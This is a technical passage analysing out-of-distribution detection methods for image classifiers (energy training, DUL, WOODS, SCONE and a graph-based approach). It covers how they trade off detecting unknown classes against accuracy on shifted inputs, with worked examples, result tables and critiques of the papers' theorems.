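Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, call this conflict the "sensitive-robust dilemma". They give a theoretical account of it and then a method that is meant to escape it. Their theorem covers detectors that use the largest softmax probability as the score. Let "cov" stand for shifted known-class inputs and "sem" for unknown-class inputs at test time, and let $L(x)$ be the outlier term from the first loss above. Then

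$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{cov}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;\geq\; C - \mathbb{E}_{\text{sem}}\sqrt{2\,(L(x) - \log K)} - 2d.$$

The left side is the cross-entropy on shifted inputs, which the paper calls the generalisation error. The quantity $L(x) - \log K$ on the right measures how far the prediction on an unknown-class input is from uniform. As the detector becomes more uncertain about deer, this quantity shrinks towards zero and the lower bound on the error for snowy cars rises.

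The last term says when the two should be linked at all. Take any two networks $f$ and $f'$ of the chosen architecture, and let $\text{TV}$ be half the summed absolute differences between their class probabilities for an input. Then

$$d = \sup_{f, f'} \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{cov}}\,\text{TV}(f, f') - \mathbb{E}_{\text{sem}}\,\text{TV}(f, f')\Big).$$

If $d$ is small, the predictions of any two networks cannot differ much more on snowy cars than on deer. This holds even when one of the networks always gives uniform predictions. Any network that gives nearly uniform predictions on deer must therefore do the same on snowy cars, assigning similar probabilities to every type of vehicle.

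The constant $C$ depends on the labels and the architecture. With ten classes and labels that are certain, the distance between a label and a uniform prediction is 0.9, and the proof gives $C \leq 2 \times 0.9 - 1 = 0.8$. If $C$ is 0.8, $d$ is 0.1, and predictions on unknown classes are exactly uniform, the cross-entropy on shifted inputs is at least $0.8 - 0 - 0.2 = 0.6$. If $L(x)$ instead exceeds $\log K$ by 0.08 on every unknown input, the bound falls to $0.8 - 0.4 - 0.2 = 0.2$. With the same $C$, once $d$ reaches 0.4, the bound is zero or less whatever the predictions are, so the theorem adds no information, because cross-entropy is never negative.

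The theorem's bound is probably uninformative for most practical networks. Suppose some setting of the weights solves the combined task, with confident correct labels on every snowy car and uniform predictions on every deer. That network differs from the always-uniform one by 0.9 on the cars and by nothing on the deer, so $d$ is at least 0.9 and the bound is negative. The theorem therefore rules out a good solution only when no setting of the weights would give one. Zhang and colleagues argue that $d$ can be small because unknown inputs are very diverse and some closely resemble known ones. Unknown inputs do vary in this way, but $d$ averages over all the inputs and uses the pair of networks that makes it largest, so a minority of confusing images reduces it only a little.

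High cross-entropy also doesn't necessarily mean low accuracy. A network that always gives the right class a probability of 0.45 and divides the rest equally among nine others makes no mistakes, yet its cross-entropy is 0.80, the highest value the bound can reach. The theorem shows when predictions on shifted inputs must be more spread out across the classes, but experiments are needed to tell whether this makes them wrong. It is plausible that noise overturns a small lead over the other classes more easily than a large one.

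The theorem does not cover detectors with a separate output branch for rejection, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Such a network can raise its rejection output for a deer without changing the three vehicle logits. But the branches usually share most of their layers, so training one can still change the features the other depends on.

### Why energy training blurs predictions too

The energy score should be able to avoid the conflict, because it contains information that the softmax discards. For example, an outlier with logits (4, 1, 0) has an energy of −4.07. Subtracting 5 from every logit raises the energy to 0.93, which makes the input look much more like an outlier, but the class probabilities stay the same because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A network could in principle learn to lower all its logits together for unfamiliar objects without changing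 its predictions.

Gradient descent doesn't take that route. The derivative of the energy with respect to logit $f_k$ is $-p_k$, so for an outlier whose energy is below the margin,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial f_k}\,(m_{\text{out}} - E)^2 = 2\,(m_{\text{out}} - E)\,p_k.$$

Each step lowers every logit in proportion to its class probability. In the example, about 94% of the first decrease goes to the largest logit, which falls until it nearly equals the others. The last row below shows what would happen if training could move the logits directly, in very small steps, until the energy reached 0.93.

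| | Logits | Energy | Class probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4, 1, 0 | −4.07 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 |
| Subtracting 5 from each | −1, −4, −5 | 0.93 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 |
| Gradient descent | −1.98, −2.02, −2.10 | 0.93 | 0.35, 0.34, 0.31 |

Both lower rows satisfy the energy loss equally well. The logits in a real network share weights, so the numbers would differ, but there is still the same pull towards uniform predictions. This pull doesn't harm the outlier, which has no correct label, but it does harm when the weights that flatten the prediction for an outlier also flatten it for a snowy car.

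Zhang and colleagues measured the entropy of predictions on shifted inputs before and after energy fine-tuning. For CIFAR-10, entropy rose from 0.11 to 1.05, out of a maximum of 2.30, when the outliers came from ImageNet-RC, a down-sampled copy of ImageNet. With TIN-597 as the outlier set, it rose only to 0.14. Yet accuracy on noisy images fell from 87.35% to 83.67% with TIN-597, a drop that the small rise in entropy doesn't seem to explain on its own.

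### Decoupled Uncertainty Learning

The proposed remedy, Decoupled Uncertainty Learning (DUL), represents two kinds of uncertainty separately. The network's outputs become the parameters $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$ of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. The sum of the parameters, $\alpha_0$, is the strength of the distribution. The predicted probability of class $k$ is its mean, $\alpha_k / \alpha_0$, so multiplying every $\alpha_k$ by the same number changes how tightly the distribution clusters around the prediction but not the prediction itself.

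Here are three possible outputs for the road camera. Differential entropy measures how spread out the Dirichlet distribution is, and values closer to zero here mean a wider spread.

| $\alpha$ for car, truck, bus | Class probabilities | Entropy of the prediction | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 10, 10 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.64 | −4.24 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.64 | −2.62 |
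| 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | −0.69 |

The entropy of the prediction measures overall uncertainty. The spread of the Dirichlet measures distributional uncertainty, which should be high when an input doesn't match the training data. DPN, an earlier Dirichlet method, trains the network to maximise both for outliers, as in the last row. DUL is meant to raise distributional uncertainty without changing the prediction, roughly as in the second row.

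DUL starts from a classifier already trained on the known classes. For each outlier, let $h_0$ and $p_0$ be the distributional uncertainty and the class probabilities before fine-tuning, and $h$ and $p$ the current ones. In most of the experiments the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\lambda \max(0,\, h_0 + m - h) + \gamma\, \text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0)\big].$$

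The first part keeps the classifier accurate on ordinary images. The second is positive until the distributional uncertainty of an outlier has risen by the margin $m$. The third is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's old and new predictions for an outlier, which is zero when they are equal and grows as they differ. It penalizes changes to the old prediction, even if the network had confidently labeled a sofa as a "truck". Zhang and colleagues first wrote this part as a constraint that the entropy must stay the same, but turned it into a penalty because constrained training is difficult.

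Total uncertainty also includes data uncertainty, the ambiguity that would remain even if the network knew the correct class probabilities. If the total stays fixed while distributional uncertainty grows, data uncertainty must shrink, as Zhang and colleagues observed on texture images.

DUL is close to energy training, despite its Bayesian terminology. In the ImageNet experiments, each $\alpha_k$ is the exponential of a logit, with negative logits first set to zero, and the network's strength $\alpha_0$ measures uncertainty. When the logits are positive, $\alpha_0$ equals $e^{-E}$, so lowering the strength is the same as raising the energy. The new part of DUL is the penalty for changing the prediction.

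Another experiment supports this. On CIFAR-10 with ImageNet-RC outliers, adding only that penalty to ordinary energy fine-tuning raised accuracy on noisy images from 79.03% to 87.45%, while FPR95 rose from 3.61% to 6.17%. This nearly matches DUL's result without using the Dirichlet output. Adding the penalty to entropy regularisation also restored accuracy, to 87.41%, but FPR95 rose from 6.63% to 29.56%. Entropy regularisation trains the model to make uniform predictions on outliers, while the penalty trains it to keep its predictions unchanged, so the model can't do both.

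### Results on CIFAR-10

For the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and created the shifted inputs by adding Gaussian noise to the test images. The unknown classes came from six datasets, including house numbers, textures and scene photographs. The table shows accuracy on shifted inputs and FPR95, both in percent, for two choices of auxiliary outliers. POEM selects outliers close to the known classes. WOODS and SCONE are designed to learn from unlabelled deployment data.

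| Method | Accuracy, ImageNet-RC | FPR95, ImageNet-RC | Accuracy, TIN-597 | FPR95, TIN-597 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, softmax score | 87.35 | 41.96 | 87.35 | 41.96 |
| Entropy | 72.57 | 6.63 | 80.51 | 11.60 |
| Energy | 79.03 | 3.61 | 83.67 | 19.36 |
| DPN | 85.52 | 4.28 | 79.23 | 17.27 |
| POEM | 78.89 | 3.32 | 83.17 | 24.34 |
| WOODS | 80.14 | 7.12 | 83.12 | 7.58 |
| SCONE | 78.80 | 7.02 | 84.68 | 8.02 |
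| DUL | 88.01 | 5.89 | 87.93 | 6.87 |

(For WOODS with TIN-597, the paper's main table has 84.68, the same as SCONE, and its appendix has the 83.12 above.)

Every method except DUL improves detection but loses accuracy on noisy images, by up to almost 15 points. Accuracy on clean images hardly changes, at 96.11% without outliers and 96.04% with entropy regularisation, so a team that tested only clean images would miss the damage. DUL's small gain over the baseline is within the variation between training runs, so it is best treated as no change. With ImageNet-RC, energy fine-tuning, DPN and POEM all accept fewer unknown inputs than DUL. DUL's FPR95 is about two and a half points higher than POEM's, but its accuracy on noisy images is nine points higher, which most users would accept.

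The results on CIFAR-100 follow a similar pattern, but every method does worse. Training without outliers gives 55.95% accuracy on noisy images and an FPR95 of 74.63%. When trained with ImageNet-RC outliers, POEM has 42.18% accuracy and an FPR95 of 9.89%, while DUL has 56.27% and 12.49%.

### How much of the loss is avoidable without DUL?

The strength of the outlier term matters a great deal. In a separate sweep on CIFAR-10, a tiny entropy weight of 0.0005 cut FPR95 from 35.15% to 8.36% and raised the error on noisy images from 9.55% to 13.58%. Making the weight a thousand times larger bought less than three further points of FPR95 and cost five more points of error. For energy, a weight of 0.0001 cut FPR95 from 20.57% to 14.69% with no loss of accuracy, whereas a weight of 0.1 more than doubled the error. The main comparison uses the largest weight in each sweep. (The sweep starts from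 a lower error than the main table, so its numbers are comparable only with each other.)

DUL also uses a lower learning rate. On CIFAR-10 the rate is 0.00005, a twentieth of that used for entropy and energy fine-tuning, while POEM and DPN train from scratch. A network whose weights change less during training tends to keep its original accuracy, whatever loss function it is trained with. The energy result with the added penalty suggests that the penalty itself helps, but measuring how much would require a comparison at equal learning rates.

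The choice of outliers is a third problem. Zhang and colleagues describe ImageNet-RC as containing all 1,000 ImageNet classes and 1,281,167 images. ImageNet includes many breeds of dog as well as cats, trucks and airliners, all of which belong to known classes in CIFAR-10. Unless someone removed these images, entropy regularisation was training the network to label a CIFAR-10 dog "dog" and to be uncertain about an ImageNet dog. The network can do both only by using differences between the two data sets, such as sharpness or how the pictures were resized. Noise could easily disturb these cues and make a known dog look like an outlier. This would affect DUL less, since it lets the network still predict "dog" for both.

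The appendix results for 15 types of corruption fit this explanation quite well. The table shows error rates on CIFAR-10 in percent.

| Corruption | No outliers | Energy, ImageNet-RC | Energy, TIN-597 | DUL, ImageNet-RC | DUL, TIN-597 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 42.35 | 73.93 | 47.25 | 42.77 | 43.61 |
| JPEG compression | 18.61 | 22.69 | 51.31 | 18.69 | 18.66 |
| Snow | 14.39 | 21.02 | 17.70 | 14.27 | 14.49 |
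| Contrast | 18.19 | 15.08 | 19.78 | 18.49 | 19.24 |
| Average of 15 | 23.64 | 31.72 | 29.59 | 23.71 | 24.08 |

Accuracy falls most sharply on glassblur when the outlier set is ImageNet-RC, and on JPEG compression when it is TIN-597. If uncertainty about outliers simply spread to everything unfamiliar, the same corruptions should suffer with either set. On CIFAR-100, energy training with TIN-597 raised the error on compressed images from 44.93% to 73.27%. One likely reason is that compression artefacts were more common in TIN-597 than in CIFAR, so the network learned to treat them as a sign of an outlier. This is inferred from the pattern of errors, and the experiments didn't test it directly. DUL stays close to the baseline throughout, which is the best evidence in its favour because the result doesn't depend on one kind of noise.

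### A much smaller effect on ImageNet

When the known images and the outliers come from the same collection, the network has fewer such cues to use. Zhang and colleagues ran this test on a ResNet-18, with 200 ImageNet classes as the known ones and the other 800 as outliers.

| Method | Accuracy on shifted inputs (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers, softmax score | 74.84 | 58.23 |
| No outliers, largest logit | 74.84 | 51.62 |
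| Entropy | 74.75 | 53.62 |
| Energy | 73.31 | 59.73 |
| DPN | 74.40 | 63.84 |
| WOODS | 74.98 | 51.71 |
| SCONE | 74.91 | 52.52 |
| DUL | 75.59 | 49.14 |

The largest loss of accuracy is about 1.5 points, so detection and accuracy hardly conflict. The improvement in detection is also small. DUL's FPR95 is nine points lower than the softmax baseline's, but only two and a half points lower than that of the largest logit, a score that needs no outliers or retraining. Energy fine-tuning made detection worse. Across the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, the average error fell from 57.9% without outliers to 57.1% with entropy regularisation and 56.9% with DUL.

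A newer outlier-exposure method also has mixed results. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) takes 100 ImageNet classes as known and 800 others as outliers. Compared with standard outlier exposure, its method, RecOE, raised accuracy on ordinary images from 77.26% to 78.90% and lowered FPR95 from 69.17% to 63.57%. AUROC fell from 85.78 to 80.78, so the detector improved at the threshold used for FPR95 but got worse overall across thresholds. The CIFAR results above show why accuracy on ordinary images can't be used as a substitute for accuracy on shifted inputs.

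### What the comparison leaves open

SCONE did poorly in these tables, but it was tested without its main source of information. It is the method closest to DUL in purpose, and it is designed to use unlabelled deployment data that include shifted known-class inputs. To match most earlier work, Zhang and colleagues assumed that no shifted inputs were available during fine-tuning, so they gave SCONE only the auxiliary outliers. The results are a fair test of SCONE under that restriction, but they aren't evidence that DUL beats SCONE when a team has unlabelled deployment data. Even without such data, SCONE's average accuracy on noisy CIFAR-100 images with ImageNet-RC outliers was 56.73%, slightly above DUL's, although its FPR95 was 47.60% and varied widely between runs.

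The experiments don't show that DUL accepts the shifted inputs it classifies correctly. The accuracy figures include every noisy image, whether or not the detector would reject it, and the FPR95 threshold comes from clean images alone.

There are signs that DUL would reject some shifted inputs. On CIFAR-10 with ImageNet-RC outliers, Zhang and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to known-class images. With DUL's regularisation, the differential entropy rose from −21.23 on clean images to −16.96 at a moderate noise level and −14.58 at the highest. The entropy of the prediction rose much less than it did without the regularisation, reaching 0.48 rather than 1.31 at the moderate level. The predictions therefore stayed fairly confident while the differential entropy, which is used to decide on rejection, rose. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026), which studies a related family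 of Dirichlet models, also found that distributional uncertainty grows with the level of corruption.

This follows from the definition of distributional uncertainty, which is meant to register any mismatch with the training data, whether snow or a deer. DUL's loss has no term to distinguish the two. Anthony and colleagues place covariate shifts on a continuum from benign corruption to artefacts that make the task impossible, so they would count some of the extra rejections as correct. Counting those rejections would require a threshold set on clean and noisy images together, or an OSCR curve that includes both.

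## Training on unlabelled data collected after deployment

A road camera that has run for a winter has already recorded many of the snowy cars and deer that its training set lacked. Nobody has labelled these images, but they cost almost nothing to collect, and they resemble future inputs more closely than outliers gathered in advance. Papers call them wild data and model them as a mixture of three distributions:

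$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1 - \pi_c - \pi_s)\,P_{\text{in}} + \pi_c\,P_{\text{cov}} + \pi_s\,P_{\text{sem}}.$$

Here $P_{\text{in}}$ is the distribution of ordinary inputs, $P_{\text{cov}}$ is the distribution of shifted inputs from known classes, and $P_{\text{sem}}$ is the distribution of inputs from unknown classes. If half of the winter's images show vehicles in snow and a tenth show animals, then $\pi_c$ is 0.5, $\pi_s$ is 0.1, and the remaining 40% of the images are ordinary. The learner also has its labelled training set, but the wild images aren't labelled with the distribution each came from.

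### WOODS

Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, introduced WOODS for the simpler mixture without shifted inputs, where $\pi_c = 0$. The method rejects as many wild inputs as it can, subject to two constraints on the labelled data:

$$\min_\theta\; P_{\text{wild}}(\text{accept}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_{\text{in}}(\text{reject}) \leq \alpha, \quad P_{\text{in}}(\text{wrong label}) \leq \tau.$$

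Rejecting as many wild inputs as possible works, even though most of them belong to known classes, because the first constraint limits how many ordinary inputs the detector can reject. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\pi_s = 0.1$, the detector must accept at least 95% of ordinary inputs, so it accepts at least $0.9 \times 0.95 = 85.5\%$ of the mixture. It can reach that minimum only by rejecting every unknown input.

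Detecting unknown inputs is harder to learn when they make up a small share, $\pi_s$, of the wild data. In the paper's guarantee, which covers two known classes, the excess error on unknown inputs is at most a constant times $(\epsilon_n + \epsilon_m)/\pi_s$, where the two $\epsilon$ terms shrink as the labelled and wild samples grow. At $\pi_s = 0.1$, the bound is ten times as large as it would be if every wild input were unknown.

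In practice the detector rejects an input when its energy $E(x)$ is above zero. Counting rejections gives no useful gradient, so training replaces each count with a sigmoid, a smooth step from 0 to 1, and replaces the count of wrong labels with cross-entropy. The two constraints then become limits on average losses, which Katz-Samuels and colleagues enforce with the augmented Lagrangian method. For each constraint, let $u$ be the amount by which the loss exceeds its limit, $\lambda$ a multiplier and $\beta$ a penalty strength. Training adds this term to the objective:

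$$\psi(u) = \begin{cases} \lambda u + \tfrac{\beta}{2}u^2 & \text{if } \beta u + \lambda \geq 0, \\ -\lambda^2/(2\beta) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The slope of this function, $\max(0, \lambda + \beta u)$, is the weight of the constraint in each gradient step. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 10$, a loss 0.02 above its limit gets a weight of 1.2, and a loss 0.1 or more below its limit gets no weight. After each epoch, the algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ according to the violation and multiplies $\beta$ by 1.1 or 1.5 if the violation exceeds a tolerance of 0.05. Outlier exposure instead uses one fixed weight, which someone has to tune.

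On CIFAR-100 with $\pi_s = 0.1$, WOODS had an average FPR95 of 11.53% over five sets of unknown classes, compared with 18.89% for outlier exposure trained on the same mixture and 59.63% for Mahalanobis distance, which used no wild data. WOODS classified 74.79% of ordinary images correctly, slightly below the 75.96% for plain training.

These results depend heavily on the test containing the same kind of unknown input as the wild data. When the wild data contained house numbers, WOODS accepted 0.52% of the house numbers in the test. When Katz-Samuels and colleagues put random photographs in the wild data instead, WOODS accepted 71.67% of the house numbers. They also used a validation set of known outliers, which a team with only unlabelled recordings wouldn't have.

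### What goes wrong when the mixture contains snowy cars

With the winter shares above, the accepted part of the mixture is

$$0.4\,A_{\text{in}} + 0.5\,A_{\text{cov}} + 0.1\,A_{\text{sem}},$$

where each $A$ is the share of that group the detector accepts. Rejecting every snowy vehicle lowers this sum by up to 0.5, while rejecting every deer lowers it by at most 0.1. Neither constraint protects the snowy vehicles, because both use only the ordinary labelled images. The best solution to the WOODS problem therefore rejects both groups.

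Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the failure in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* and proposed SCONE as a remedy. In their main experiment, the known classes are those of CIFAR-10, the shifted inputs are CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, and the unknown inputs are house numbers from SVHN. With the shares above, WOODS rejected 58.49% of a validation sample from the mixture. If it rejected all the house numbers and 5% of the ordinary images, it rejected about 93% of the noisy ones.

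Classification gets worse too, because training that raises an image's energy also flattens its prediction. WOODS labelled only 52.76% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 75.05% for plain training without wild data. Its accuracy on ordinary images was still 94.86% and its FPR95 was an excellent 2.11%, so the problem doesn't show up in either of the usual measures.

The damage depends on the type of corruption. WOODS reached 94.76% on images with defocus blur, but only 38.22% on images seen through frosted glass. One likely reason is that the network barely distinguishes mildly blurred images from ordinary ones, so the constraint on ordinary images also protects the blurred ones.

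*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a newer comparison of detectors for plant pathology, tests WOODS but doesn't address this failure. Its wild data combines held-out plant images with ImageNet-O, a set of unrelated photographs. The paper describes the method's assumption about data as the most realistic in the study. But a farm's images would also include known diseases photographed under new lighting or with a new camera, and the mixture has no separate source of these.

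### SCONE's energy margin

SCONE changes one number in the WOODS problem. Ordinary inputs must now have energy below a negative margin $\eta$, instead of merely below zero:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \mathbb{1}\{E(\tilde{x}_i) \leq 0\} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \mathbb{1}\{E(x_j) \geq \eta\} \leq \alpha, \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \mathbb{1}\{\hat{y}_j \neq y_j\} \leq \tau.$$

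The $\tilde{x}_i$ are wild inputs and the $x_j$ labelled ones. Setting $\eta = 0$ gives WOODS again. For training, SCONE uses the smooth version

$$\min_{\theta, w}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,wE(\tilde{x}_i)}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w(E(x_j) - \eta)}} \leq \alpha, \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_j -\log p_{y_j}(x_j) \leq \tau,$$

where $w$ is a learned slope, and the solver is the same. (The WOODS paper prints its sigmoids with the opposite sign, which a learned $w$ can absorb.)

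The objective still rewards rejecting snowy cars. The idea is that sunny cars need large logits to have low energy, and if the network varies smoothly, images with similar features will also have large logits. A snowy car close enough to a sunny one would then keep a low energy and the right label. In the experiments, adding the margin lowered the typical energy of ordinary images from about −5 to about −16 and brought the energies of noisy images closer to those of ordinary ones.

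### What the proposition proves

Bai and colleagues formalise this for two classes. Let $z$ be an input's features under a fixed feature map, and let $h(z)$ be the difference between the two logits. They set the logits to $h/2$ and $-h/2$, so the sign of $h$ gives the label. They assume three things:

- Every shifted input has features within a distance $\delta$ of some ordinary input of the same class.
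- The function $h$ is $L$-Lipschitz, which means that it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance.
- Both constraints hold exactly, so every ordinary input has the right label and an energy below $\eta$.

Proposition 3.1 then states that if

$$\eta < -\log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}L\delta,$$

the classifier labels every shifted input correctly and the detector accepts it.

The proof is short. The energy is

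$$E = -\log\big(e^{h/2} + e^{-h/2}\big) \geq -\log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}|h|,$$

because neither exponential exceeds $e^{|h|/2}$. An ordinary input with $E < \eta$ must therefore have $|h| > -2\eta - 2\log 2$. Take a shifted input $z_c$ of the first class and its ordinary neighbour $z$. Moving from one to the other changes $h$ by at most $L\delta$, so

$$h(z_c) \geq h(z) - L\delta > -2\eta - 2\log 2 - L\delta.$$

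The condition on $\eta$ makes the right side positive, so the label is correct. The argument for the second class is the same with the signs reversed.

With $L = 4$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the margin has to be below $-0.69 - 1 = -1.69$. If $\eta = -2$, the logit difference is at least 2.61 for ordinary inputs and at least 0.61 for shifted inputs, so the right class gets a probability of about 0.65 or more. If $\eta = -1.5$, the lower bound for shifted inputs is −0.39, so the label could be wrong.

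However, the part about acceptance is trivial, because the detector in this construction accepts every input, including every deer. It rejects only inputs with energy above zero, and the energy never exceeds $-\log 2$, or about −0.69, because the sum $e^{h/2} + e^{-h/2}$ is never below 2. The result therefore gives no information about detecting unknown classes. It also doesn't explain why wild data is useful, because the objective equals 1 whatever the weights are, and the wild inputs don't affect which weights are chosen.

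The part about labels is correct, but it is about ordinary classification margins. Lowering $\eta$ doesn't help by itself either. Doubling $h$ everywhere doubles both the logit difference and $L$, so the shifted inputs stay on the same side of the boundary. The conditions can only hold if ordinary inputs of different classes lie more than $2\delta$ apart, in which case the features already mostly separate the classes.

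### What the margin does in practice

The experiments support SCONE better than the theory does. In the table below, the rejected share is the part of a validation sample from the mixture that has energy above zero. All values except the margin are percentages.

| Margin $\eta$ | Accuracy on shifted inputs | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | FPR95 | Rejected share of mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (WOODS) | 52.76 | 94.86 | 2.11 | 58.49 |
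| −1 | 55.55 | 94.88 | 2.56 | 57.53 |
| −2 | 58.47 | 95.00 | 3.19 | 55.54 |
| −10 | 84.69 | 94.65 | 10.86 | 17.30 |
| −20 | 84.57 | 94.81 | 19.04 | 16.23 |
| −50 | 84.56 | 94.83 | 19.24 | 16.20 |

Lowering $\eta$ from 0 to −10 raises accuracy on shifted inputs by almost 32 points, but it also raises FPR95 from 2.11% to 10.86%. Lowering $\eta$ further only makes detection worse.

Without labelled shifted images, a team can't use accuracy to choose the best margin. Bai and colleagues instead pick the margin at which the rejected share (last column) suddenly drops, since measuring it needs no labels. The ideal share here is 10%, the proportion of house numbers. At $\eta = -10$, the detector still rejects known-class inputs amounting to at least 7.3% of the mixture, but this is a large improvement. The heuristic probably works less well when shifted inputs are rare, because the drop would be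 small. Bai and colleagues also tested no margins between −2 and −10, where the whole change happens, so a milder margin might have reduced detection less.

The benefit grows with the share of shifted inputs in the wild data. The next table shows this for the same three datasets, with $\pi_s$ fixed at 0.1.

| $\pi_c$ | Accuracy on shifted inputs, WOODS (%) | Accuracy on shifted inputs, SCONE (%) | FPR95, WOODS (%) | FPR95, SCONE (%) |
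|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.44 | 76.52 | 1.18 | 1.60 |
| 0.1 | 73.65 | 78.27 | 1.47 | 10.61 |
| 0.2 | 65.55 | 80.70 | 2.19 | 9.97 |
| 0.5 | 52.76 | 84.69 | 2.11 | 10.86 |
| 0.9 | 52.84 | 86.18 | 1.80 | 13.68 |

The first row suggests that the margin does almost nothing for accuracy unless training also includes shifted images. The row may not be a clean test, because the caption gives $\eta = -10$ for the whole table but the text describes choosing the margin separately for each mixture. The proposition can't explain why shifted images would matter, because it doesn't use wild inputs. Batch normalisation is one possible explanation. It rescales a network's internal values using averages over the training batch, so noisy images in the batch would adapt those averages to noise, whatever the labels. The paper doesn't test this.

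The margin's gain in accuracy doesn't always justify the increase in false positives. On defocus blur, the margin raised accuracy only from 94.76% to 94.86%, while FPR95 rose from 0.88% to 11.19%. On frosted-glass blur, it raised accuracy from 38.22% to 69.32%, and FPR95 rose from 1.63% to 12.80%.

Results were similar at larger scale on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. With noisy ImageNet images as shifted inputs and iNaturalist plants as unknown ones, SCONE's accuracy on shifted inputs was 65.34%, compared with 44.46% for WOODS, but its FPR95 was also higher, at 27.13% compared with 10.50%. The comparison leaves out plain training, so it doesn't show whether SCONE benefited from the wild data or only avoided most of the harm. On PACS, where the shift is between photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the gain was small. SCONE averaged 86.4%, compared with 85.7% for plain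 training and 86.3% for the best generalisation method, and on sketches it was almost two points below plain training.

### How well SCONE detects unknown classes

On CIFAR-10, SCONE labels 80% to 86% of noisy images correctly, depending on which unknown classes are in the mixture, compared with 75.05% for a plainly trained network. Its detection results are less convincing. The next table gives FPR95 in percent for five sets of unknown inputs, where LSUN-C and LSUN-R are cropped and resized versions of the same collection of photographs. The first three detectors are scores computed from a plainly trained network and use no wild data.

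| Unknown inputs | Energy | Mahalanobis | ViM | WOODS | SCONE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 35.59 | 12.89 | 21.95 | 2.11 | 10.86 |
| LSUN-C | 8.26 | 39.22 | 5.90 | 1.80 | 10.23 |
| LSUN-R | 27.58 | 42.62 | 36.80 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Textures | 52.79 | 15.00 | 29.35 | 39.10 | 37.15 |
| Places365 | 40.14 | 68.57 | 21.95 (doubtful) | 30.48 | 37.56 |

On LSUN-C, both ViM and plain energy detect out-of-distribution inputs better than SCONE, even though SCONE trained on a mixture containing LSUN-C images. On Textures, Mahalanobis distance and ViM also do better than SCONE. No single score is best on every set, so a team that didn't know which unknown inputs to expect might still prefer SCONE, but it outperforms specialised detectors on only some of these sets.

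ViM's Places365 results are doubtful because the FPR95 of 21.95% and AUROC of 95.48 are identical to its SVHN results. The Places365 results for ODIN, a refinement of the softmax score, are also identical to those of the softmax score itself, and the ones for Mixup, which trains on blended images, are identical to its Textures results. These look like copying errors, so they are not a reliable basis for ranking methods on Places365.

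The caption of the main results also swaps the two proportions. It gives $\pi_s = 0.5$ and $\pi_c = 0.1$, whereas the description of the experiment gives $\pi_c = 0.5$ and $\pi_s = 0.1$. The description is correct, because the SVHN results exactly match the row for $\pi_c = 0.5$ in the mixing-ratio table. The error matters because detection would be much easier to learn from a mixture with 50% unknown inputs.

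### Connecting images through a graph

SCONE relies on snowy cars lying close to sunny ones in the network's features, but it does little to put them there. Wang and Li (2024), in *Bridging OOD Detection and Generalization*, train the features for this purpose. They treat every augmented image (a cropped, blurred or recoloured copy) as a point in a graph, and connect two points by a weight

$$w_{xx'} = c_u\, w^{(u)}_{xx'} + c_l\, w^{(l)}_{xx'}.$$

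The first part is the probability that both points are augmentations of the same image, which needs no labels. The second is the probability that they are augmentations of two labelled images of the same class, summed over the classes. The constants $c_u$ and $c_l$ set the relative weights of the two parts.

If $w_x$ is the total weight at a point, the normalised graph is a matrix with entries $w_{xx'}/\sqrt{w_x w_{x'}}$. Its leading eigenvectors give each point a short list of coordinates, in which strongly connected points lie close together. The matrix is far too large to factorise directly, so Wang and Li train a network $f$ with an equivalent loss:

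$$\sum_{x,x'} \Big[-2\,w_{xx'}\, f(x)^\top f(x') + w_x w_{x'}\big(f(x)^\top f(x')\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term pulls connected images together, and the second pushes arbitrary pairs towards being unrelated. (The version in the paper's main text swaps the constants for labelled and unlabelled data, but the derivation in its appendix gives the form above.)

Their theory uses five images, which here can be a sunny car, a sunny truck, a snowy car, a snowy truck and a deer. Let $\rho$ be the probability that an augmentation leaves class and conditions alone. Let $a\rho$ be the probability that it turns an image into one of the same class in the other conditions, and $b\rho$ into one of the other class in the same conditions. Both $a$ and $b$ are small, and links to the deer are smaller still. For $c_u = 5$ and $c_l = 1$, the eigenvalues are approximately

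$$1, \quad 1, \quad 1 - 4b, \quad 1 - \tfrac{9}{2}a, \quad 1 - 4b - \tfrac{9}{2}a.$$

The first eigenvector groups the four vehicles and the second isolates the deer. Of the next two, one separates cars from trucks and the other separates sun from snow. If the network keeps only three directions, the third is whichever of these two has the larger eigenvalue.

Suppose $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.04$. The class direction has eigenvalue 0.84 and the weather direction 0.775, so the network keeps the class direction, and a classifier trained on the sunny vehicles labels the snowy ones correctly. If we swap the values, the class direction has eigenvalue 0.80 and the weather direction 0.82, so the network keeps the weather direction, and cars and trucks become indistinguishable even in sun. In general, the method succeeds when $b < \tfrac{9}{8}a$. Without labels the condition is $b < a$, so the labels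 help only a little in this example.

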